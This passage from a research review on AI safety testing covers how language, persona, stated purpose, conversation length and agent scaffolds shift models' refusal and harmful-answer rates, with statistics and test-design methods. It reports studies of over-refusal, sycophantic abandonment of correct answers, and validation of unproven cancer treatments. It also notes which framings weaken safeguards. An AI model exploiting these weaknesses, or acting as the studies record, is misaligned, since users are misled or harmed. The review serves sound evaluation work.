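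Vij and colleagues recommend testing several judge models, varying the language and wording of their instructions, and automatically sending borderline replies for human review. They also want clearer rules for borderline cases, more labels for garbled and off-topic replies, and annotators who can't see the judge's verdict and who check each other's work. Human labels also have errors, as the four Korean reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same reply again.

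### What keyword detection misses

Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and can work well on short, formulaic replies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with human labels on XSTest, a test for over-refusal. Phrase matching agreed with the annotators on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a model trained to classify replies, agreed on 96.3%. The comparison left out replies on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to classify. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching on similar evidence, but notes that it depends on models refusing in standard phrases.

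Phrase matching does much worse on varied text. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labeled 450 replies from a large training data set and counted every reply that failed to deliver what the user asked for. The most widely used phrase list found 4% of these, and another found 5%. Across the whole data set, most of the replies that the first list flagged were ordinary answers containing a phrase such as "I cannot". The test was harsh, because the lists were built to score attacks and many of the failures were replies to unanswerable questions. Still, it shows that a list validated on one kind of reply may fail on another.

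Partial help is one cause of measurement error. In the joint exercise, some Malay replies said that the model could not help and then gave the information anyway. A search for refusal phrases counts these replies as refusals, and it counts a reply as full help if it leaves out the dangerous step without saying so.

A model may also reject the premise of a message. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. When the user said that the model's friends disagreed, some models replied that they had no friends. A phrase list could easily miss that reply, and the study's LLM judge counted it as withdrawing the answer. Such replies made up between 50% and 99% of the withdrawals the judge recorded, depending on the model.

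The language of a reply can also affect whether a refusal is counted. *No for Some, Yes for Others*, which studied personas, looked for English phrases at the start of each reply. The same list would miss a refusal in isiZulu. Translating it would not be enough for Farsi, where refusals often began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative without ever saying no. In the joint exercise, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and the other did so for 3%, so an English phrase list could detect many of the first model's refusals and almost none of the second's.

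Punctuation can affect a measured refusal rate. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that its search for "I can't" missed replies with a curly apostrophe, so it changed the search and checked most of the less certain matches by hand. If one model or scaffold uses curly apostrophes more often than another, the original search would make the first look less likely to refuse.

LLM judges avoid many of these errors. In Gringras's scaffold study, rescoring with a judge overturned most of the exploratory findings. But a judge's labels can change from one pass to the next. Glass and Miron ran their judge five times over the same 4.2 million replies, and more than half of the replies flagged in any one pass were not flagged in all five. Repeating the judgment identifies uncertain labels, but it can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

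### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even with perfect labels, a small sample can produce a difference by chance or miss a real one. To compare rates p₁ and p₂ in two separate groups of prompts, a tester needs about this many prompts in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons with no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a difference of the stated size. For a rise in the harmful-response rate from 5% to 10%, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

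Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many replies as detecting a main effect of the same size. An interaction is the difference between two effects, while a main effect is their average, and the difference between two equally uncertain estimates has four times the variance of their average. A 5-point main effect needs about 860 replies in total, a 5-point interaction about 3,440, and a 2.5-point interaction about 13,760.

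With 50 prompts per condition, a study has only about a 16% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%. The true rate would have to reach about 24% for the study to have 80% power. A small study that finds a significant difference will also tend to exaggerate it. With 50 prompts in each group, even a lenient test needs a gap of at least 8 points (zero harmful answers in one group and four in the other), so any significant increase would overstate a true 5-point effect.

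Xu's dialect test used 50 requests, so its highest rate from translation alone, 8%, is four harmful answers. A test that small can't show that the dialects had no effect. Marx and Dunaiski's single-turn test was about the same size. But 50 requests would be enough to detect the largest effects, such as the rise from 1.3% to 50.0% when GPT-5.2 ran inside DrugAgent.

Repeating each prompt helps less than adding new ones, because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.5 (an invented figure), 150 replies from running 50 prompts three times each give about as much information as single replies to 75 different prompts. Sending the same prompts in both conditions can help much more. In the best case, where every prompt that fails in the first condition also fails in the second, about 150 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 5% to 10%. If failures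 in the two conditions are unrelated, using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

### Prompts kept because they once worked

Researchers often start from prompts that have already produced a harmful answer, since prompts that never work provide little information. This selection can make two conditions look different even when their true rates are equal. For example, if half of 1,000 prompts succeed 20% of the time in English and never in isiZulu, and the other half do the reverse, the true harmful-response rate is 10% in both languages. A tester who tries every prompt once in English and keeps the successes will have about 100 prompts, all from the half that works in English. When she runs these again in both languages, about 20% will succeed in English and none in isiZulu.

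Rerunning the prompts removes the luck of the first try, but not the advantage that selection gave to English. Marx and Dunaiski's multi-turn test may have this problem, because they translated conversations that had already worked in English. That choice could account for part of the gap between English (73%) and isiXhosa (46%). Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing prompts without looking at results from either condition, or by applying the same test in both and keeping any prompt that passes in at least one.

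### Levels that change several things at once

A level can differ from its baseline in more than the attribute being tested. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay translation used a milder word meaning "copy". A difference between the replies would therefore reflect the wording of the request as well as the language. The same problem affected IatroBench's doctors and Kanke's debate coach, where other things changed along with the profession or role.

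A shift caused by wording is hard to detect when a study uses one wording per level. In an earlier study, Aamir and Bin Adil used one sentence for each type of objection and found that the odds of a small Llama model giving up a correct answer were about four times as high after an emotional objection as after a plain one. When they used five wordings of each type, the difference disappeared. But three of the new wordings introduced another problem. They led models to withdraw their answers 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the original sentences, mostly because they no longer asked the model to reconsider and it responded to the premise instead.

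Researchers who use several wordings per level therefore need to check the wordings as well as average the results across them. The dialect and persona experiments with Gemma and Llama, described earlier, used only one wording per level.

### The minimum to report

For readers to trust that an attribute changed a model's behavior, a study should report at least:

- the exact model version and the date of the test;
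- the number of separate prompts, tries per prompt and wordings per level;
- where the prompts came from, how many the researchers discarded, and whether they used results from one of the conditions to choose;
- everything that changes between the levels, with a native speaker's check of any translation;
- separate rates for refusals, harmful answers, safe answers and failed answers, with a rule for partial help;
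- the judge's sensitivity and specificity at each level, measured against people who could not see its labels;
- a confidence interval for the difference itself, which allows for repeated prompts and for errors by the judge;
- how many comparisons the researchers made, and which they had planned.

If the judge is inaccurate, or much more accurate at one level than at another, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favorable result.

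## Which attributes matter most when several are varied together?

The largest changes described so far came from agent software, assigned personas and stated purposes, and some of the smallest came from dialect. These figures come from separate experiments, so they can't be used to rank the attributes. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to medical trials. If one trial reported two-year survival on a new drug and another reported three-year survival on the standard one, nobody would use the two figures to choose between the drugs.

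Experiments on deployment attributes differ in at least four ways. They use different models, which can respond differently to the same attribute. For example, the DrugAgent scaffold made GPT-5.2 far more harmful but not GPT-6-Luna. They also use different prompts, and Kanke's comparison of framings with claims covered only requests for dishonest arguments. They start from different baselines, and a model that already refuses 95% of requests can't refuse 10 percentage points more. Finally, researchers choose which levels of each attribute to test. The persona experiments used extreme personalities, and many of the language experiments used languages that models handle badly.

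Varying several attributes on the same models and prompts removes most of these differences, although the results still depend on the levels chosen for each attribute. Three experiments that do this are large enough to compare attributes.

### Sixteen models, three tasks and fifteen personas

*No for Some, Yes for Others* tested 16 small and medium-sized open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on three labeling tasks. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. The tasks were harmless, so the study measured only over-refusal.

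Each prompt asked how one of 15 kinds of person, such as a Muslim person or an able-bodied person, would label the text. The study calls these personas, but the prompts neither described the user nor told the model to play a role. The prompts used nine phrasings, which combined three wordings with three levels of strictness about the answer's format. The loosest level let the model answer freely, and the other two required only a label.

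Fifteen personas and nine phrasings make 135 versions of every text, which was too many to run. The researchers instead used Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates averages from randomly chosen combinations. They drew ten versions of each text and kept the personas and phrasings about equally common. This produced 127,010 prompts for each model and about two million replies in all.

The study ranks the choice of model first, then task, persona and phrasing. Average refusal rates across the three tasks ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 45% for Llama2-13B. By task, refusals averaged 1.4% on logic, 5.6% on politeness and 14.7% on offensiveness. By persona, they ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person, with a White person second highest at 12.3%.

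### The index behind the ranking

The ranking uses a sensitivity index based on the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the cost of moving it. For an outcome with only two values, refusal or no refusal, it is the difference between two refusal rates. The index is then

ι = Σ w_x |p_x − p| / [2p(1 − p)]

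p is the overall refusal rate, p_x is the rate at level x of the attribute, and w_x is the share of prompts at that level. The numerator is how far the refusal rate moves, on average, when we learn the level. The denominator is the chance that two randomly chosen replies differ, which is the largest value the numerator can take. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025) explain in *gsaot* that the index is 0 only if the attribute has no bearing on the outcome and 1 only if it determines the outcome.

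With the three tasks weighted equally, the index calculated from the published refusal rates is about 0.68 for the model, 0.37 for the task and 0.17 for the persona. These values are rough, but their order matches the study's ranking of the three attributes.

The index can't be negative, so chance differences push it up. If 15 personas all had a true refusal rate of 8% and a tester collected 100 replies for each, the index would average about 0.14 even though persona made no difference. *No for Some, Yes for Others* had over 100,000 replies per persona, so its ranking is hardly affected by chance, but chance could easily distort the ranking in a small study.

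### What the ranking hides

Two Llama 2 models from 2023 account for 72% of the refusals. Without them, the index falls to 0.58 for the model and rises to 0.42 for the task, so the model still ranks above the task, but by a smaller margin.

Phrasing ranked last partly because its effects were in opposite directions. The table shows refusal rates on the offensiveness task for five models. The last column is calculated from each model's overall rate.

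| Model | Free answer | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61% | 84% |
| Llama2-13B | 74% | 94% |
| Llama3-8B | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52% | under 1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 40% | under 1% |

Demanding a label removed nearly all refusals in two models but raised the refusal rate by about 20 points in the Llama 2 models. Phrasing is not the least important attribute for Qwen1.5-32B.

Some of these refusals may be ordinary answers. The study counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal, but two of the three free-answer wordings asked whether a certain person would classify the text in one of two ways, and a model could answer that with "No". The study's regression fits this explanation, since the odds of a recorded refusal were about a fifth as high for the third wording, which was not phrased that way, as for the first.

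The persona index also compares the 15 personas only with each other, so it leaves out the effect of naming a person at all. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B never refused when the prompt named no person and refused 17% of the time when it named one. Gemma2-9B's refusal rate rose from almost 0% to 13%. Some of these increases may have another cause, because the prompts without a person also asked the question differently.

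The study concludes that personas matter less in newer models. In Llama and Qwen, this is largely because the newer models almost stopped refusing. Llama3.2-3B refused at most 0.1% of prompts on any task, so its refusal rate could hardly differ between personas. Gemma's refusal rate on offensiveness instead rose from 0.2% in the first 7B model to 13% in Gemma2-9B. All 16 models are now old. Every prompt was in English, so the study could not rank language against the other attributes.

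### A variance share is not an effect size

Gringras's scaffold study used another measure, the share of variance explained, which was 0.5% for the scaffold and 15.1% for the benchmark. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the share is

Σ w_x (p_x − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

The top line is the variance between levels, and the bottom line is the total variance. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time at one level of an attribute and 25% at the other. The share depends on how common the riskier level is:

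| | Riskier level is half of cases | Riskier level is 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harmful-response rate | 15% | 6% |
| Variance between levels | 0.0100 | 0.0019 |
| Total variance | 0.1275 | 0.0564 |
| Share of variance explained | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Wasserstein index | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Effect of the attribute | 20 points | 20 points |

In both columns, a user at the riskier level is five times as likely to get a harmful answer. The shares look small because most of the variance lies within levels. Even at the riskier level, three in four replies are not harmful, and we can't tell which ones from the level alone.

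Scaffold can therefore account for only 0.5% of the variance even when one scaffold causes a real problem. The average safety scores for Gringras's four setups alone imply a share of about 0.4%, although one of the four, map-reduce, lowered safety by 7.3 points. The Wasserstein index and the variance share also use different scales. In the table, the index is about five times the share for the same data, so an index of 0.37 for task in one study can't be compared directly with a share of 15.1% for benchmark in another.

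Both measures depend on how often each level occurs, so testers can use them to find what accounts for most of the variation in real traffic. This requires realistic frequencies, but most experiments weight every level equally. To find out how well the model protects a particular group of users, a tester needs the difference in rates.

### Personas and social groups in Chinese models

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.4 million replies from Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. Each Chinese prompt asked for a statement about one of 240 social groups, using one of six templates that ranged from a request for something good to a request for something toxic. The system prompt assigned either no persona or one such as "a bad person" or a historical dictator. The researchers ran every combination three times and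 counted it as refused only if all three replies were refusals, which gives lower refusal rates than counting single replies.

The social group was strongly associated with refusal in all four models. Refusals rose most for groups defined by sexual orientation, race, disease or disability, and differed little between groups defined by age or education. Templates that openly asked for something harmful also raised refusal strongly. Personas had less consistent effects. Most lowered refusal in Qwen and Ernie, several raised it in DeepSeek, and many had no clear effect in Hunyuan.

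Liu and colleagues conclude that the social group is a dominant influence on refusal and overrides the persona. Calling it dominant is a fair reading of the estimates, though their size depends on the baselines. Social groups were compared with regional groups, and personas with no persona. The study could not test whether the social group overrides the persona, because that is an interaction between attributes and the analysis used a separate regression for each one.

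The social group ranks first for refusals, but the persona ranks first for toxicity in at least two of the four models. Toxicity was scored from 0 to 1 in replies that were not refusals. In DeepSeek, the personas of ancient and early medieval dictators raised the score by almost 0.40, while the largest increase from a social group was about 0.13. In Qwen, the largest increases were 0.145 for a persona and 0.06 for a group. In Hunyuan, the two increases were about equal.

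### Cancer advice and the user's beliefs

*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) used an experimental design that can show interactions between attributes. It tested 14 models in 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 unproven ones. A simulated patient asked five scripted questions about a treatment, slanted either toward it, for example by calling it effective, or against it. The models received all five questions in one conversation or as five separate prompts.

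GPT-5-mini scored the five replies together. It labeled them unsafe if the total score was low or if any reply contained a critical failure, which in nearly all cases was promotional text. These are the shares of unsafe results:

| | Slanted toward the treatment | Slanted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven treatment | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| Standard treatment | 8.7% | 13.4% |

A positive slant raised the unsafe rate by about 5 points on average across the two kinds of treatment, and a standard treatment raised it by about 3 on average across the two slants. But a positive slant raised the rate by 13.8 points for unproven treatments and lowered it by 4.7 for standard ones, an interaction of 18.5 points. The unsafe rate depended on whether the treatment and the slant together put the user at odds with the medical evidence. It was 14.4% when they did and 5.1% when they didn't. The 4.7-point drop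 for standard treatments could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Conversation format had a similar effect. The unsafe rate was 14.7% for separate prompts and 5.2% for a single conversation. Most studies of longer conversations find the opposite. Both formats produced five replies, so extra chances to fail can't explain the difference. Kouzy and colleagues suggest that the early questions let the models establish a cautious position. They also note that some of the separate prompts made little sense alone, such as one that thanked the model for advice it had never given. The script did not adapt to the replies, so the user applied less pressure than the simulated attackers in other studies.

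Whether format and belief interact depends on the unit:

| | Belief fits the evidence | Belief conflicts with it | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 8.2% | 21.2% | 13.0 points | 3.0 |
| One conversation | 2.2% | 8.1% | 5.9 points | 4.0 |

Kouzy and colleagues found no significant interaction between a mistaken belief and the use of separate prompts on the odds scale (p = 0.57). In percentage points, the effect of a mistaken belief was about 7 points larger with separate prompts. A rough calculation that treats the results as independent gives p = 0.03 for that difference.

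The study's judge rated 61 of 88 pilot conversations as strong, while human annotators rated 42 as strong, so the true unsafe rates are probably higher than reported. The annotators rated only two pilot conversations as weak, too few to check how well the judge detects weak ones.

Here too, unsafe rates varied more between models than with any of the attributes. They ranged from 0.8% to 36.8% across models, though the highest rate is based on only 38 results. A company testing a finished product has already chosen its model, so it needs to know which attributes matter for that model. A ranking averaged over 14 or 16 other models may be wrong for it.

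### The best current estimates

The table below gives the most useful estimate for each attribute, in percentage points. The outcomes differ from row to row, so comparing the estimates does not show which attribute matters most.

| Attribute | Estimated change | Study and models | Consistent direction? | Known interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English to six African languages: refusal of harmful requests −15, harmful answers +1 | Akinode and colleagues: 16 models, some from 2026 | Refusal mostly falls; harm varies | Model; source of the requests |
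| Dialect | Standard English to AAVE: over-refusal +1; to Singlish: −4 | Haq and Saldías: Gemma-3-12B | No | None measured |
| Stated identity | White man to Black man: over-refusal +8 | Haq and Saldías: Gemma-3-12B | Unclear | User's politics with the request's politics, in GPT-3.5 |
| Claimed profession | Layperson to doctor, with other changes: critical actions completed +13 | Gringras: five models, early 2026 | Mostly | Model; whether the action conflicts with safety training |
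| Assigned persona | Neutral to the average of 24 strong personalities: harmful answers +14 to +25 | Li and colleagues: four open models | No, depends on the persona | Model; method of imposing the persona |
| Stated purpose | None to political campaign: refusal +48 in Claude Opus 4.7, +67 in GPT-5.5, almost no change in two others | Kanke: four models from 2026 | No, depends on the purpose | Model; rest of the request |
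| Number of turns | One to seven, under pressure: unsafe dialogues +18 | Liao and colleagues: ten models, some from 2026 | No, fell in the cancer scripts | Model; user's beliefs, if measured in points |
| Context length | No document to a related one: safe replies −33 in GPT-4o, partly from a second try | Lu and colleagues: 16 models, mostly from 2024 | Yes | Model; content of the text |
| Scaffold | Direct use to map-reduce: safe answers −7 | Gringras: six models, early 2026 | No | Model; benchmark; type of attack |
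| Answer format | Multiple choice to open-ended: safe answers +5 to +20 | Gringras: five models, early 2026 | Yes, on three safety benchmarks | Model; benchmark |

The model appears in the last column for eight of the ten attributes. The estimates for the other two, dialect and stated identity, come from only one model.

### Comparisons that no study has made

A few experiments vary language together with another attribute. Nawal and colleagues also varied the language a model had to answer in after fetching a web page. Answering in the page's language instead of English raised the harmful share from 50.3% to 57.4%. The share rose for Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and fell for Swahili. The language of the answer is therefore a separate attribute from the language of the request. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) crosses English and five Indian languages with five testing-related cues,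 on both harmful and harmless requests.

Other studies vary two attributes without fully crossing them. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, includes prompts with and without added cues, but it fully compares English, Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu only on the prompts without cues. Marx and Dunaiski found a clear effect of language in multi-turn conversations and none in single requests, but the two tests used different requests, so the number of turns may not explain the difference.

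No published experiment appears to have varied language, the user's identity, conversation length and the scaffold together on the same harmful requests. Several pairs also seem to be untested:

- dialect and stated identity, with every combination included;
- a claimed profession and the language of the request;
- a claimed profession and the number of turns, with the clinical or technical facts unchanged;
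- language and the number of turns, with the same final request at every length;
- language and the scaffold, with the same harmful requests sent to the bare model and to an agent;
- an assigned persona and the scaffold.

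## Which attributes should an input model include?

No published experiment ranks all the deployment attributes, but testers have to choose among them because the number of combinations grows quickly. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) considers eight attributes with five levels each, which make 390,625 combinations. Running each once at five seconds per test would take more than 20 days.

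### Criteria for inclusion

A tester can decide whether to include an attribute by asking five questions:

- Does it vary in the intended deployment, or could an attacker vary it?
- Have several studies found an effect on current or recent models?
- Does the effect reverse between models?
- Does it have a known interaction with another attribute?
- Could leaving it out hide a severe harm?

An attribute that can't vary needs only one level, the deployed one. For example, if a product always runs inside the same scaffold, every test should too. For an attribute that can vary, a yes to any of the other questions is a good reason to include it. A reversal matters because the tester can't predict from published results which way the effect will go in her own model. Severity matters because leaving out an attribute that affects safety can hide a dangerous failure completely, while including one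 that doesn't wastes some tests.

An attribute with an average effect near zero may still belong in the input model. Large effects can cancel across models, as they did for sycophancy under Gringras's map-reduce scaffold. They can also cancel across the levels of another attribute. Suppose that switching from English to isiZulu raises the harmful-response rate by 10 points without tools and lowers it by 10 points with them. The main effect of language is then zero, but the interaction is 20 points. An average can also hide an effect that occurs in only a few models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's rise in harmful answers in African languages.

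A tester can therefore drop an attribute safely only after measuring its effect on the model she will deploy. The confidence interval should be narrow enough to exclude any change large enough to worry her. The effect should also be small at each level of the other attributes most likely to interact with the one she drops.

### Verdicts on the attributes

These verdicts are for a general-purpose model that the public can use:

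| Attribute | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Include | Refusal falls in many recent models; the effect on harm reverses between models |
| Stated purpose | Include | Very large effects in two recent models, almost none in two others; any user can state one |
| Number of turns | Include | More unsafe dialogues in recent models, but fewer in the cancer scripts |
| Scaffold and tools | Include | DrugAgent raised failures by 0 to 70 points, depending on the model; agents can also do harm by acting |
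| Claimed profession | Include for medicine, security and biology | Severe harm possible from both refusing and answering; no study isolates the claim |
| Stated identity | Include for products that store facts about users | Unequal refusal in one model and unequal help with illegal acts in others, all now old |
| Assigned persona | Include for products that give the model a character | Large effects that depend on the persona and the model |
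| Context length | Include for products that accept documents or run long tasks | Effects in nearly every model tested, but most date from 2024 |
| Answer format | Include for software that makes the model pick an option | Consistent effects on three safety benchmarks; little evidence on harmful requests |
| Dialect | Screen first | Small or inconsistent effects, few chat models tested |
| Invented setting | Screen first | One model and one harmless task |

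Language belongs in the input model even though its average effect on harmful answers is close to zero. This applies even to a product sold only in English, at least in adversarial tests, because an attacker can translate a request. The user's claimed profession belongs mainly because of the harm that could follow if the model handles the claim badly. The model might help an impostor with a dangerous pathogen if it accepts every claim, or fail a doctor in an emergency if it accepts none.

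"Screen first" means that a team should run a small preliminary experiment to decide whether to include the attribute. Too few studies have tested dialect and invented settings to rule out an effect on safety behavior. A company whose customers mostly write in Singlish should include dialect without waiting for more research.

### Choosing the levels

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, describe the usual way to handle an attribute with many possible values. The tester divides the values into classes and tests one value from each, which works only if the system behaves roughly alike within each class. "Low-resource language" would be a poor class because harmful-response rates differ so much among the languages it covers, so naming individual languages works better.

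An input model should split conversation length into at least two attributes, the number of turns and the context length. Reasonable levels for the number of turns are 1, 6 and 50, because Salmani and Lewis found that safety declined steeply at first and more slowly later. For context length, a tester could use no added text, about 500 words and several thousand words, because text beyond the first 500 words affected some models but not others.

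Some attributes apply only when another attribute has certain levels. For example, pressure from repeated requests needs more than one turn. In *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019) recommend adding an empty level for such cases, with constraints that require it when the attribute doesn't apply and forbid it when it does. Pressure would then have the levels "low", "high" and "not applicable", and every one-turn test would use "not applicable".

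Constraints can also combine to rule out a pairing that no single constraint excludes. If a product's tools accept only English, and it can load long documents only through those tools, no test can pair a long document with isiZulu. Testers can easily overlook these implied constraints, so it is better to have software check the whole list.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company tests a public chat service that can look up short records with tools. The service doesn't accept documents, so context grows mainly with the number of turns, and one attribute can stand for both. The tester chooses these attributes:

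| Attribute | Number of levels | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard category | 8 | Kinds of harmful request, such as fraud or weapons |
| Language | 4 | English, Kiswahili, isiZulu, Yoruba |
| User claim | 3 | None, relevant profession, irrelevant profession |
| Framing | 3 | No stated purpose, teaching, open intent to harm |
| Conversation depth | 3 | 1, 6 or 20 turns |
| Tools | 2 | Off, on |

The input model should include the hazard category, even though it describes the request rather than the situation, because the safety institutes found that the kind of harm mattered as much as the language.

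There are 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,728 combinations. A tester who can't run them all can aim for t-way coverage, in which every combination of levels of any t attributes appears in at least one test. Pairwise coverage (t = 2) needs at least 32 tests, because there are 8 × 4 = 32 pairs of hazard and language and each test can contain only one. Three-way coverage needs at least 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 tests for the same reason. In general, as Qin and colleagues explain, the minimum without constraints is at least the product of the t largest numbers of levels. Sometimes more tests are needed, but here suites of 32 and 96 are possible.

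The pairwise suite is so small because each test covers many pairs at once. A test sets six attributes, so it covers 15 pairs, and the whole input model has only 209. But each test covers only 20 three-way combinations, so 32 tests can cover at most 640 of the model's 973, leaving at least a third untested.

Now add one constraint: the tools accept only English.

| | Possible combinations | Pairwise coverage | Three-way coverage |
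|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1,728 | 32 tests | 96 tests |
| Tools only in English | 1,080 | 33 tests | At least 104 tests |

The constraint removes more than a third of the combinations but makes both suites larger. In a pairwise suite of 32 tests, each hazard appears in English exactly once. Each hazard must also appear with tools on, and the constraint allows tools only in English, so all eight English tests must have tools on. That leaves no test of English with tools off, so the suite needs a 33rd test. Wu and colleagues note that a constraint always reduces the number of possible tests but can make the required suite larger or smaller.

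Ignoring the constraint would be worse. If half of the 24 tests in other languages had tools on, those 12 would not run properly. Each is the only test of its hazard-language pair, so 12 of the 32 pairs would go untested while the coverage report still showed 100%. Wu and colleagues call this the masking effect.

### Screening uncertain attributes

Screening means varying many candidates at once in a small, balanced experiment, then spending the rest of the budget on those that seem to matter. Suppose that a tester is unsure about dialect, invented setting, stated identity, claimed profession and context length. With two levels each, they make 32 combinations. She codes the levels of each attribute as +1 and −1 and runs only the 16 combinations for which

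x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅ = +1

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses this design to study five choices about how to train small language models. Each level of each attribute appears in eight of the 16 combinations, and for any four attributes, every combination of their levels appears exactly once.

This design needs fewer replies because each one helps measure all five attributes. With 60 harmful requests in each combination, the experiment produces 960 replies, 480 at each level of each attribute. By the earlier calculation, about 430 per level are enough to detect a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%. Testing the five attributes one at a time against a shared baseline would take six groups of 430, or about 2,580 replies, and could not measure interactions.

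The design measures interactions less precisely than main effects, so 960 replies would reliably reveal an interaction only if it were about 10 points or more. It also can't separate the interaction between two attributes from the interaction among the other three. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* warns that a small measured figure may therefore hide two large effects in opposite directions.

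Plackett–Burman designs can screen many attributes in very few runs, but they can estimate only main effects, according to SAS's *Plackett-Burman Designs* (2008), a page from a statistics software manual. An interaction between two attributes can be mistaken for the main effect of a third, or cancel that effect out. This is a serious drawback for language models, which often show large interactions.

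Other fields use similar but larger screens. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a trial of six changes to the feedback that health services receive after clinical audits. The researchers assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 possible combinations to find the best candidates for later testing. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used a 16-run screen of five factors to look for main effects only, then ran a separate experiment on fewer factors to study interactions. A safety tester with a small budget could do the same.

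After the screen, the tester should keep any attribute with a clear main effect or interaction, and any whose confidence interval still includes a change that would worry her. She can let the dropped attributes vary at random in later tests instead of fixing each at one level. This takes no extra tests and gives her another chance to notice an effect the screen missed.

### Do most failures involve only a few attributes?

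Pairwise and three-way suites work well only if most failures depend on few attributes. The evidence for this comes from ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of those studies, of medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the 109 flaws described in enough detail to analyze, and the most complex depended on four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures depended on only one or two conditions, and none on more than six. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this pattern the "interaction rule" in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* and recommends testing four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance, because pairs alone miss too many failures.

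The software evidence has gaps. The other 233 medical recalls didn't include enough detail to count the conditions, and those recalls may have been the more complicated ones. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, by Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, suggests that bugs that are hard to reproduce involve more factors. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behavior depends on sequences of events. Both 20-turn conversations and long agent runs are sequences of events.

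Language models raise a further objection because their answers are partly random. A faulty combination of settings usually fails every time in ordinary software, but in a language model it may raise the harmful-response rate from 2% to 6%, so a single test will probably miss the problem. Cody and colleagues similarly note that testing each combination once may be inadequate for machine learning in general.

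Repeated runs partly answer this objection. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) describes a four-attribute experiment on prompts for a DeepSeek model, with eight independent replies for every combination. The tester then compares rates, and the assumption becomes that interactions among three or more attributes are small.

A three-way interaction is the amount by which the interaction between two attributes changes with the level of a third. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) instead subtracts the baseline and the separate effect of each attribute from the result with all three attributes changed. The remainder also includes the interactions between pairs of attributes, so a large value doesn't show that a failure requires changing all three.

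In the persona experiments, Gemma-3-27B's harmful answers jumped when a persona was calm, conscientious and agreeable. This could be a three-way interaction, but it could also come from calmness combined with just one of the other traits.

If interactions among three or more attributes are small or follow a pattern, a tester can predict them instead of measuring them. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried this in *TestifAI* on four image tasks and one text task. They altered the inputs, for example by blurring images or adding typos, each at several levels of severity, and measured the share that a classifier still got right. If the alterations act independently, the shares multiply, so if accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate alterations, the predicted accuracy under all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

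Because alterations often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the results of every test with at most two alterations and used it to predict the rest. With three possible alterations, they trained it on 91 tests and predicted the other 125. More than 90% of the estimates for all 216 tests were within 10 points of the true accuracy, though this includes the 91 used for training. In the harshest region, which included no training tests, the error in the average was at most 10.9 points.

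In the worked example without the constraint, the same method would need only the 127 combinations that change at most two attributes from a baseline, with many replies for each. But an error of 10 points, which may be tolerable for a classifier's accuracy, is larger than many of the harmful-response rates that testers want to measure. Nobody appears to have tried the method on refusals. Arif and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail when three alterations together have an effect that the pairs don't predict. In their experiments, adding some three-way tests improved the predictions, so a safety tester should run some as a check.

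### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

A covering suite can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. If a combination produces harmful answers 10% of the time, it takes 29 independent replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, or 149 if the rate is 2%. Even 32 tests without a harmful answer are compatible with an average rate of up to about 9%.

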